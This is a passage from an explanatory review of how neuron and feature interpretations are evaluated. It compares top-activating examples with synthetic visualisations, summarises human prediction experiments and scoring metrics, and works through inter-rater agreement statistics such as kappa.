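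To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection, though they knew which collection the sentences came from. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top tens for neurons and 82% of those for directions with random weights, but in only 14% of the random sets. The annotators were therefore not just imagining the patterns in the top tens. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

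Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction are often close neighbours. Neighbours tend to share a theme, even if the direction has nothing to do with it. The ten northernmost houses in one country might all be fishing cottages, and in another they might all be ski lodges, though "north" doesn't mean "fishing" or "skiing". The four collections are rather like different countries, since a simple classifier could use BERT's numbers to identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy.

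A few unusual sentences also appear in many of the lists. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions account for 48% of the top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is a top example for 56 neurons. Removing the most unusual sentences did not eliminate the effect. The annotators also contributed to it, because some saw patterns much more readily than others. One found about 0.6 per set, and another found 1.6.

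Pooling the collections might not solve the problem. When the researchers compared the collections in pairs, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other cases, every sentence in one top ten activated the neuron more than every sentence in the other, so a pooled top ten would leave out the weaker theme. Using a model's training data would at least match the examples to what the model has learned, but strong themes could still keep weaker ones out of the top examples.

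However, some directions in BERT do keep a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by each neuron's activation, then checked whether a particular word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. These associations cover the whole range of activation, and the researchers think they would be hard to spot from top examples. The study covers one model and mostly one layer, so it can't show how often the problem arises elsewhere. Even so, their advice to test an interpretation on several datasets is worth following because it takes little effort.

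### Looking beyond the top ten

Another remedy is to sample from more of the unit's activation range, as the curve researchers did with unit 379. Ten photographs drawn at random from those that strongly activate the bicycle unit would include three bicycles on average, whereas the ten top-ranked photographs all show bicycles.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, sampled the whole range of activation in a small language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and wanted to know whether the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. One of the model's neurons was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A person scored samples from neurons and features without knowing which was which, and the features scored much higher. (Anthropic, the company behind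 the research, also came to doubt the top-example measure that Elhage and colleagues had used in *Softmax Linear Units*.)

The researchers had built the features hoping they would be easier to interpret, so a scorer who knew which were features might have favoured them, on purpose or by accident. Blinding prevents this, though a scorer can still see themes that aren't there. The comparison between features and neurons is therefore more trustworthy than either score on its own.

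Even a good sample is of limited use if the researcher then has to sum it up in one description. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each unit of a language model five descriptions:

1. Collect 1,000 pieces of text from across the top 1% of the unit's activations.
2. Sort them into five clusters by meaning.
3. Show a language model the 20 pieces with the highest activation in each cluster, and ask for a short description of what they share.
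4. Measure how similar the five descriptions are. If they differ a lot, the unit is probably polysemantic.

PRISM's descriptions of one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL included both indefinite articles and quantities, although an earlier list had identified the neuron as possibly having a single meaning.

To test a description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fitted it, then compared how strongly the unit responded to these and to 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a fitting text activates the unit more than a random one, so a description no better than chance scores 0.5. On neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older method that writes one description per neuron scored 0.64. PRISM, which writes five, scored 0.85 when only the best description counted and 0.65 when all five did.

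The 0.85 score gives PRISM an advantage because it counts only the best of five descriptions. Comparing 0.65 with 0.64 is fairer, and suggests that a typical PRISM description is about as good as the older method's single description. PRISM is still an improvement if its five descriptions cover different things. On sparse autoencoder features from Gemma, however, the average was 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

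Kopf and colleagues also asked seven people to label the clusters for eight units and rate how well the labels belonged together. The ratings broadly matched PRISM's similarity scores, though eight units is a small sample. PRISM always produces five descriptions, so it will miss some subjects for a unit that responds to eight, and give five versions of the same description for a unit that responds to one. It also leaves out everything below the top 1% of examples. For the bicycle unit, the top 1% would be 500 photographs, a quarter of those that make it fire strongly.

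### Testing the score itself

A researcher with a better sample and better descriptions still needs a formula for scoring the descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 such formulas by corrupting a concept's labels in two ways, each of which should lower a sensible score. In the Missing Labels test, the researchers delete half of the concept's labels at random, as if the description had become too narrow. In the Extra Labels test, they add false labels at random until the concept has twice as many, as if the description had become too broad.

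The bicycle unit's top-example score can stay the same when the labels get worse. Suppose someone adds false bicycle labels to 1,000 of the 49,000 photographs that don't show a bicycle. The top-example score stays at 100%, because the top ten photographs all had the label already. The share of strong firings that match the label rises from 30% to about 31%, because some of the false labels land on photographs that activate the unit. But the correlation falls from 0.41 to about 0.29.

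Suppose someone deletes half of the true labels instead. The top-example score falls to about 50%, so it passes this test, and the correlation again falls to about 0.29. But the share of labelled bicycles that the unit detects stays at about 60%, because the deletions remove detected and missed bicycles at the same rate. A researcher who relied on that share would not notice that the description had become too narrow.

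To pass, a formula's score had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests. The researchers ran the tests on real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Five formulas passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first
- intersection over union, which divides the strong firings that fit by all the photographs that either activate the unit strongly or show the concept (600 / 2,400, or 0.25, for the bicycle unit)
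- the F1-score, which combines the share of strong firings that fit with the share of the concept caught
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the same two shares over many thresholds

The share of strongly activating examples that fit the concept never fell in the Extra Labels test, on real or simulated units. (The paper calls this share "recall", whereas Zhou and colleagues and Gale and colleagues call it "precision", because the names swap depending on whether the description predicts the unit or the unit predicts the concept.) Most of the failures came from rare concepts. When a concept is present in more than 10% of inputs, nearly every formula passes the test, but most interesting concepts are much rarer.

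A good formula can also fail because of how the examples are chosen. Some studies of language models use half top examples and half random ones to save effort. Correlation passes both tests on a random sample but fails the Extra Labels test on this mixture. In the bicycle collection, 25 random photographs would usually include none of the 1,000 false labels, so the mixture would miss them almost as often as the top ten does.

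PRISM's scores have the opposite bias. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that scores based on newly generated examples favour descriptions that are too narrow, because those examples leave out much of what activates the unit. This matters for PRISM because dividing a unit's examples into clusters tends to produce narrow descriptions. When Kopf and colleagues used more clusters, each unit's best description scored higher but the average score fell, as one would expect if the scoring favours narrow descriptions.

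The researchers who proposed the two tests consider them a minimum requirement. They also scored right and wrong descriptions of units whose meaning they already knew, mostly in output layers, and checked how reliably each measure ranked the right ones highest. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, while the top-example share scored 0.67. They add that cosine similarity isn't safe even though it passes the tests, because it depends heavily on a unit's average activation. They recommend testing a description on different data from the data that suggested it. The workers who named themes for Zhou and colleagues did not do this. Even with separate data, a correlation calculated on Quora questions could be quite different on novels.

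### The two methods compared

A correlation needs a label for every example in the sample, including those that don't activate the unit. This loses much of the appeal of a top ten, which someone can look through in a minute. The table compares the basic forms of ranking and inspection by eye, without any of these remedies.

| | Inspection by eye of a synthetic image | Top-k ranking |
|---|---|---|
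| Cost | A separate optimisation for each unit, then a person's time | One run through the dataset serves every unit; scoring then needs labels or a person's time |
| Repeatability | The image can change with the starting noise and the penalty, and the verdict can change with the viewer | The same data always give the same list; scores from labels repeat exactly, but scores from people may not |
| Dependence on the dataset | Low, unless the penalty uses an image generator, which has learned from a dataset of its own | High: a different dataset can suggest a different theme |
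| Dependence on labels | None | None for the list; complete if a program does the scoring |
| Finding concepts nobody has labelled | Possible, if the viewer recognises what the image shows | Possible only if a person names the theme |
| Typical false positive | An image that looks like an object because of the penalty or the generator | A unit with a consistent top ten and a mixture of other things below it |
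| Typical false negative | A unit that responds to something real that viewers can't name or the image doesn't capture | A unit whose concept is missing from the dataset, has no label, or appears mainly below the top ten |

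## Experiments on whether visualisations help people predict a unit

When viewers only decide whether a picture makes sense, nothing in the procedure can show that they are wrong. Asking them to predict what activates the unit is a stricter test because their answers can be checked. For example, asking a viewer who accepted the dog's-head image in *Feature Visualization* whether a spoon would activate the unit would have exposed the mistake. Prediction is also fairer to units whose subject has no name, because viewers can recognise the subject in a new image without having to describe it.

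Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this test to compare the two methods on hidden units in InceptionV1. They made the synthetic images with the technique from *Feature Visualization*. They included top activating photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised to find the photographs more useful.

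### One forced-choice trial

Each trial concerns one channel, and its activation for an image is the average over the channel's map. In the fullest version, a trial goes like this:

1. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine images that activate the unit very strongly. On the other side are nine that activate it very weakly. These 18 reference images are either all synthetic or all photographs.
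2. In the middle are two new photographs, the query images. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly.
3. The participant clicks on the photograph that they think activates the unit strongly. The click also records how confident they are, from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows which photograph was the right one.

Participants have no time limit. The query images are photographs even when the reference images are synthetic, because researchers mainly want to explain how a network handles ordinary inputs.

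Someone who guesses every time will be right in about half of the trials, so 50% is the score for knowing nothing. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2 × accuracy − 1

On this simple model, a score of 82% means knowing the answer 64% of the time, and a score of 92% means knowing it 84% of the time. Real participants are often partly sure, so these figures are rough.

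### Photographs against synthetic images

The first experiment tested ten people familiar with convolutional networks on 45 units from nine stages of the network. With no reference images, they did little better than chance. They got 82% right with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and they were much more often very confident in them.

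The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts and 13 lay people. Each trial showed either one or nine strongly activating reference images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images in all four arrangements. When the only reference was one strongly activating image, they scored 65% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph.

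In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 260 online workers but tested only nine of the original units. Half the workers saw synthetic images and half saw photographs.

| Participants | Reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
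| 10 experts | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| 23 experts and lay people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| 23 experts and lay people | 1 strong | 65% | 73% |
| 260 online workers | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65% | 84% |

Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every experiment, but the score for synthetic images ranged from 65% to 82% with the same arrangement of reference images. These experiments used different people and units, so 82% is not a general measure of how useful synthetic images are.

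Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference. With only 10 experts and 13 lay people, they could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, viewers evidently don't need to know how a convolutional network works to do well at this task.

They also tested whether the units that researchers choose to show in papers are unusually easy to predict. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were hand-picked to be interpretable, mostly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on these than on random units. The difference was not significant for synthetic images or photographs separately, but it was when both were analysed together (p = 0.035). Hand-picking therefore seems to matter a little for prediction. The experiment doesn't show whether random units look as coherent as hand-picked ones.

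Synthetic images sometimes helped participants more than photographs did. For one unit, nine of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and four did with photographs. For another, four chose correctly with synthetic images and nine with photographs. Ten answers are too few to conclude much about a single unit, but the reversal is a reason to look at both kinds of image when both are available. The units that were easiest to predict seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. Units were harder to predict when their reference images had little in common, or when the decisive detail was small, such as an eye.

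### Accuracy and the feeling of understanding

Before the main trials, participants saw synthetic images for three units beside photographs that activated the same units. They rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs, from −100 to +100. The average rating was close to neutral, although all three units came from the hand-picked set, and ratings varied widely between participants. Participants in the second experiment rated the images again at the end, and the ratings had risen significantly for only one of the three units.

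In interviews afterwards, participants said that some synthetic images were intuitive and that others matched no concept they could understand. A few found the images exhausting to interpret, and four said their first "gut feeling" was more reliable. The researchers admit that they were often surprised when participants chose the right photograph, and that they couldn't explain how the participants had done it.

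People in these experiments often predicted correctly from pictures that they did not find intuitive. Inspection by eye relies on the viewer's feeling that a picture makes sense, so a viewer may reject a picture that contains useful information. Borowski and colleagues also cite a study of text and tabular data by Hase and Bansal, in which people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was did not predict how well they performed with it.

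### Why the task favours top examples

Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve, so they took the query images from the extremes. They ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by how strongly each one activated the unit. The weakly activating query image came from the bottom 20 photographs. The strongly activating one came from ranks 91 to 110, and the strongly activating reference photographs came from higher ranks. More than 99% of the photographs never appeared in any trial for that unit.

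This makes the task easier with any reference images, but it helps more when they are photographs. The reference photographs and the correct answer come from the same narrow range at the top of the ranking, so they are likely to resemble each other. A participant who sees nine dog snouts and then a tenth can match them without working out whether the unit responds to snouts, wet noses or fur. Synthetic images lack this advantage, and they typically activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation once an image activated the unit as strongly as a top photograph, but the results hardly resembled anything meaningful.

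The researchers anticipated the objection that the task is unfair to synthetic images. They answer that people want explanations of how units respond to natural inputs, and that supporters of synthetic images claim these images show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If they do, the images should help with photographs too. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that synthetic images are the better guide to strong activations. It doesn't show how well either kind of image would help with moderate ones, and the researchers say their results may not carry over to less extreme query images.

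Participants can also reach the right answer by elimination. If one query image clearly resembles the weakly activating references, the other must be correct, even if the participant doesn't know what the unit responds to. A few participants reported doing this, so the researchers tested leaving out the weakly activating images in the second experiment. Participants tended to score lower without them.

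Elimination also relies on information that the network may not use. The researchers measured activations before InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero, and the weakly activating images had negative averages. A photograph that drives the unit far below zero and one that leaves it just below zero rank far apart, but much of the difference in activation doesn't reach the next layer.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

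Supporters of synthetic images could accept that photographs are better for matching other photographs and still argue, as *Feature Visualization* does, that only synthetic images separate causes from correlations.

Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict what happens when part of the cause disappears. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding about 16% of the image. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

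The experiment covered 18 units in InceptionV1, with 50 online workers in each of five groups:

- one group saw nine synthetic images
- one saw nine top photographs
- one saw a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- one saw top photographs in which everything was blurred except the patch that mattered most
- one saw no reference images

The workers who saw no reference images scored 60%. Those who saw synthetic images scored 68%, and the other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Every group with reference images did significantly better than the group without them, but the groups with reference images did not differ significantly from each other.

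The benefit looks even smaller when compared with simple rules that ignore the unit. Choosing the copy in which the patch hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy in which it hid the plainer area. Workers who saw nine optimised images beat these rules by only about five percentage points.

If synthetic images showed people the causes of activations and photographs did not, people given synthetic images should have done better than those given photographs. The results do not support that claim, but they are not strong evidence against it either, because the task may not be sensitive enough to detect the difference. The blurred photographs directly marked the part that mattered, yet they helped no more than the other images. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the workers.

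The patch is part of the problem because a square that covers 16% of a photograph may hide both a dog's eyes and much of its face, so a viewer who knows which of them the unit responds to has no advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patch's fixed size and shape limit the test's precision. A smaller patch that followed the outline of the eyes would test the distinction between eyes and face more directly.

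The experiment also tests what people learn from an image, not what the image does to the network. Stripes in an optimised image may well make a unit fire, even though such images did not help the workers predict the effect of the patches any better than photographs did.

### Newer visualisation methods

These experiments used one network and one visualisation method, from 2017. Researchers have since developed methods for larger networks, where the older method tends to produce repetitive, unreadable patterns. The papers introducing two of these newer methods also report experiments on people.

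Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image is a sum of broad and fine waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its peaks fall. On recent networks, the older method produces images whose fine waves are far stronger than those in a photograph. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and optimises only the phases.

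The researchers tested MACO with a version of the patch task on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small pieces. In a pilot, people with no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one of the two patches often covered only background. The researchers then made the task harder by moving that patch onto a different object or another part of the same object.

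The analysis covered the answers of 174 participants. MACO's images helped significantly more than the older method's images, which did not help significantly more than no images. The paper reports the effect in odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Compared with no images, MACO's images multiplied the odds by about 2.0 or 2.5, depending on whether a mask faded out the less important parts of each picture. A person who would score 60% without images would score 75% to 79% with them.

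But all the units came from the output layer, where each corresponds to a label such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognises broccoli in the visualisation can find it in the photograph, but the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. The result is weaker evidence about hidden units, which have no labels and are the main reason for making visualisations.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, did test hidden units. Their method doesn't try to make the activation as high as possible. For a hidden unit, it works like this:

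1. Collect the patches of real photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Record the activations that these patches produce in earlier layers, giving more weight to those that matter to the unit.
3. Optimise an image until its own weighted activations have a similar distribution.

In one study, 58 volunteers rated VITAL's images more highly than MACO's. For hidden units, they judged how well each synthetic image matched photographs that strongly activate the unit. This comparison favours VITAL, because its images are built to resemble such photographs in the network's earlier layers. In another part of the study, which avoided this problem, people described a picture of an unnamed class in their own words. Their descriptions were closer to the right label for VITAL's images than for images from the other methods.

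Görgün and colleagues also ran a patch task with 42 people, using four output units and nine hidden units from ResNet50. For the hidden units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older method. If each person answered once per hidden unit and the answers were split evenly among the three methods, each method had 126 answers, of which 120, 112 and 110 were right. VITAL's lead over MACO would then be eight answers, which could plausibly be due to chance.

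The high scores are also hard to interpret. The older method reached only 68% when Zimmermann and colleagues tested it, so this version of the task was probably much easier. Görgün and colleagues report no result for people who saw no explanatory images. In the pilot for MACO, people without those images scored 83%, so people might reach most of a score of 87% or even 95% using the photographs alone.

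Neither MACO's test nor VITAL's included a group that saw top photographs, so neither shows that a newer method beats them. MACO beat the older method in its own test, and photographs tied with that method in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment. These results can't be combined to conclude that MACO would beat photographs, because the older method helped significantly in only one of the two experiments, which suggests that the two versions of the task are too different. Fel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that MACO beats photographs. They cite the earlier finding that dataset examples are more useful, a criticism that MACO only begins to address.

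Even if VITAL did outperform photographs, that would not show that synthetic images are better than top examples, because VITAL builds its images from top examples. The images depend on the dataset, and they were no longer coherent when the researchers chose the reference photographs at random. If a unit's top patches all show one theme and the patches that activate it more weakly show another, a VITAL image will probably show only the first. It may summarise the top examples well, but it can't serve as an independent check on them.

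### What a high score leaves untested

On InceptionV1, a unit's top activating photographs helped people more than synthetic images did when people compared whole photographs, and about as much when they compared patches. Both tasks used photographs from the top of the unit's activation range. For the patch task, Zimmermann and colleagues used each unit's 20 most activating photographs out of about 600,000. They found that people tended to do better when the two copies of a photograph differed more in activation. Borowski and colleagues planned to try query images with more similar activations.

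The choice of query images can greatly affect participants' scores, as the invented bicycle unit shows. The unit fires strongly on 2,000 of 50,000 photographs, and 600 of those 2,000 show a bicycle. If the 110 photographs that activate it most all show bicycles and the 110 that activate it least show none, a participant who sees nine bicycles as references will choose the bicycle in every trial and score 100%.

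Now suppose that the researcher draws the strong query image at random from all 2,000 strong firings, and the weak one at random from the other 48,000 photographs. The strong image shows a bicycle only 30% of the time, and in nearly all of those trials the participant is right. In nearly all the others, neither image shows a bicycle and the participant has to guess:

accuracy ≈ 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65

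With the same unit and the same nine reference photographs, the participant's score would fall from 100% to about 65%.

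## How disagreement between raters is measured and handled

A forced-choice trial has a right answer, so researchers can check each participant's answer against the network, but they can compare a judgement that a unit is meaningful only with other people's judgements. These often differ. When Bolukbasi and colleagues asked two people to look for patterns in sets of sentences, one found more than twice as many as the other.

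### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose Ann and Ben look at visualisations of the same 100 units and accept or reject each one.

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann accepts | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Ann rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 70 units, so their raw agreement is 70%. But they would have agreed on many units without looking at them. If Ann accepted 70% of units at random and Ben accepted 60% at random, they would both accept 42% (0.7 × 0.6) and both reject 12% (0.3 × 0.4), which makes 54% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges get beyond that:

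κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ann and Ben's kappa is about one third.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two raters judge 100 units. They both accept 85, both reject 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each rater accepting five of those. They agree on 90% of the units, but each accepts 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 82% (0.81 + 0.01) and kappa is only 0.44. If each had accepted half of the units, with the same 90% agreement, kappa would be 0.80.

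The lower figure reflects a real weakness, even though the two judges rarely disagree overall. Of the ten units that Ann rejects, Ben rejects only five. When nearly every unit passes, the judgements are useful mainly for identifying the few that fail, and the judges often disagree about which those are. The full table shows this directly, so it is worth publishing along with kappa.

Kappa also treats a difference in strictness as disagreement. Suppose Ann accepts 70 of 100 units and Ben accepts only 60 of those 70. They might rank the units in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for accepting one, but their kappa would be 0.78.

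For more than two judges, researchers often use Fleiss's kappa. It measures agreement as the share of pairs of judges who agree, and calculates chance agreement from how common each verdict is overall. The scale has the same meaning.

### A blinded comparison of 660 neurons

Elhage and colleagues found that raters differed in strictness when they tested a new design for language models. They wanted each neuron to respond to one thing, and thought that making neurons compete might help. Their design, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), multiplies each neuron's value by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights in a layer add up to 1, and the largest values get most of the total. A neuron with a value of 4 among zeros keeps nearly all of its value, but four neurons with a value of 1 keep only a quarter each. The design therefore preserves a property that the model represents with one neuron and weakens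 a property spread over many.

The researchers had to judge hundreds of neurons to find out whether the design worked. They could not investigate each one thoroughly, since the curve detectors alone had taken months. Instead, they spent a minute or two on each neuron and accepted it if one theme explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They expected to accept some neurons wrongly and reject others wrongly, because a quick theory can be wrong and a correct one can take longer to find.

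The researchers compared ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, from one layer to 64 (about 50 billion parameters), and drew 60 neurons at random from each model. Some of the researchers judged the neurons themselves. Because they had an interest in the outcome, they saw the neurons in random order without knowing which model each came from.

In the four smaller model sizes, the raters accepted about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons. In the largest, they accepted 33% and 42%.

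Sixty neurons are a small sample of a model. If the true share of acceptable neurons is p and the researchers draw n at random, the standard error of their estimate is

√[ p(1 − p) / n ]

For a share of 35% and 60 neurons, this is about 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 23% to 47%. A difference between two such estimates is even less certain:

| Models compared | Neurons per design | Ordinary | SoLU | Difference in points | Approximate 95% interval |
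|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical size from 1 to 40 layers | 60 | 35% | 60% | 25 | 8 to 42 |
| All four of those sizes together | 240 | 35% | 60% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% | 9 | −8 to 26 |

The improvement in the smaller models is therefore well supported. The result for the largest model is compatible with no improvement, but also with one as large as in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated for an annotator to identify in two minutes, or that SoLU may work differently in a deep model. Chance could explain part of the largest model's lower score, but probably not all of it, because 42% is about 2.5 standard errors below the 60% that SoLU neurons scored in the smaller models.

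They also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that used the SoLU models' extra rescaling step but not SoLU itself. Its score was about halfway between the other two, so the rescaling may explain some of the improvement.

These intervals don't account for differences between annotators. One annotator accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two each accepted about 40%. Each of the three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. The 20-point gap on ordinary neurons would be too large to attribute to sampling even if each annotator had judged a different 100 of the 300.

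After discussing this, the researchers concluded that the annotator had a higher standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. The written rule allowed this because it mentioned the "strongest firings" without defining a cutoff. The annotator's strictness about small activations may also explain why they were no harsher on SoLU neurons. SoLU shrinks small activations, so the annotator would have had less reason to mark those neurons down.

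Blinding kept the comparison fair despite the annotators' different standards, because each annotator applied the same standard to both designs. All three accepted a larger share of neurons with SoLU. The size of its advantage is less certain, since the acceptance rate tripled for one annotator and rose by half for the other two. The share of interpretable neurons in an ordinary language model is even less certain. It could be 20% or 40%, depending on the annotator.

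After publication, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about the measure itself. Top examples show only whether a neuron responds to one thing when it is strongly active. The researchers had hoped that neurons that pass this test would also tend to respond to one thing in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least once people start designing models to do well on the test.

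Such a design could have misled the SoLU annotators. Used alone, SoLU made models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller. An extra rescaling step removed this loss in performance, but the researchers came to suspect that it did so partly by enlarging the properties that SoLU had shrunk. The annotators saw the activations before rescaling, so a neuron could seem to respond to one thing while still passing several unrelated things to the next layer at low strength. Better agreement between the annotators would not have exposed this, because they all looked at the same strong firings. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the same group switched to blinded scoring of examples from the whole range of activation.

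### Noisy raters and rare concepts

Looking beyond the strongest activations takes far more judgements, and researchers often pay online workers to make them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, wanted to make this affordable for image networks. A worker sees a description of a unit and 15 images, and selects those that fit. The researchers then correlate these labels with the unit's activations. Labelling a dataset of 50,000 images for one unit and one description costs about $600, so testing a few thousand units could cost around $1 million.

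Even then, many of the labels would be wrong. The researchers estimate that a worker misjudges about 23% of images. A common remedy is to ask three people and accept the majority verdict, which is wrong only if at least two of them are. If they make their mistakes independently, that happens with probability

3 × 0.23² × 0.77 + 0.23³ ≈ 0.134

An error rate of 13.4% is far too high for a rare concept. If 1% of the 50,000 images show a bicycle, for example, 500 contain one and 49,500 do not.

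| Who decides | Bicycles correctly labelled | Other images wrongly labelled "bicycle" | Share of "bicycle" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 385 | 11,385 | 3% |
| Majority of three | 433 | 6,651 | 6% |
| Majority of nine | 483 | 1,731 | 22% |

With three workers, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones by about 15 to one. A unit that fired equally on all 500 bicycles and on nothing else would have a correlation of 1 with the true labels, but only about 0.21 with the majority's labels. Someone who didn't know about the labelling errors would wrongly conclude that "bicycle" described the unit poorly.

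A majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take this into account. They start with a prior probability that the image shows the concept, then adjust it for each vote. If every worker errs 23% of the time, the odds become

odds after voting = odds before × (0.77 / 0.23)^(yes votes − no votes)

so each "yes" multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and each "no" divides them by the same amount. One version of the method starts from a probability of 5% for every image. With three workers, this gives:

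| Votes | Majority verdict | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | Yes | 66% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | Yes | 15% |
| 1 yes, 2 no | No | 1.5% |
| 3 no | No | 0.1% |

When two workers see a bicycle and one doesn't, the two are most likely mistaken. The method labels the image with a 15% probability of containing a bicycle instead of rounding to yes or no, so a doubtful image has only a small effect on the correlation.

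Another version takes the prior from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches text. If SigLIP's probability for a bicycle is 50%, the same two-to-one vote raises it to 77%. The researchers found that combining votes this way cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

They also reduced the number of images. A random sample of 180 would contain fewer than two bicycles on average, and about one sample in six would contain none. They therefore use importance sampling, which selects informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. It works like this:

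1. Use SigLIP to guess which images show the concept.
2. Combine the guess with the unit's activation to estimate how much each image contributes to the correlation.
3. Draw most of the sample in proportion to these estimates, and a fifth of it from all images equally.
4. Give each image less weight the more its chance of selection was raised. An image drawn at ten times the normal rate counts for a tenth as much.

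The last step keeps the estimate unbiased even if SigLIP's predictions are poor, but poor predictions make the estimate less precise. With 180 images and no errors in the labels, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts that it barely recognised, the error stayed at 27%.

Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Together, the two techniques cut costs by a factor of about 40, so Oikarinen and colleagues could run their study for $2,160 instead of about $90,000. The study covered 100 units in each of two networks, with descriptions from five automated methods. For each description of a unit, three workers judged 180 images.

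The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. The researchers think it did best because it was the only one designed to describe a unit's whole range of activation.

The scores depended heavily on how the researchers combined the votes. In one network, a vision transformer, the average score for Linear Explanations was 0.12 with a majority vote, 0.10 with the 5% prior and 0.25 with the SigLIP prior. The method came first each time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. The ranking still needs some caution. Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so the SigLIP prior may favour them, and with the 5% prior, the method's lead over the next best was not statistically significant in either network.

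### What was rated, and on what scale

The same study shows how much kappa can vary with the judges and the task. To validate their techniques, the researchers first had workers judge images for ten units and compared the answers with ImageNet's labels. Three of the researchers then rated some of the images for the same units.

| Judges | What they judged | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the researchers | Images for ten units, with ImageNet classes as concepts | 0.77 |
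| Online workers | Images for the same ten units | 0.40 |
| Online workers | Automated descriptions of ResNet-50 units | 0.27 |
| Online workers | Automated descriptions of vision transformer units | 0.19 |

The gap between 0.77 and 0.40 is mainly due to the judges. The workers earned five cents for a task that took about 15 seconds, and the researchers presumably took more care. The further drop to 0.27 and 0.19 has more to do with the automated descriptions. Some were poor, and one method sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't name anything a judge could look for in a photograph.

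Kappa can be lower when a concept is rare, even if the judges and the difficulty stay the same. Two workers who each err independently on 23% of images will agree on about 65% of them, however common the concept is. If half of the images show the concept, their kappa is 0.29. If only 1% do, it is 0.02, because they would both answer "no" most of the time anyway. A kappa near zero alone therefore doesn't show that the judges were careless or that a unit is meaningless.

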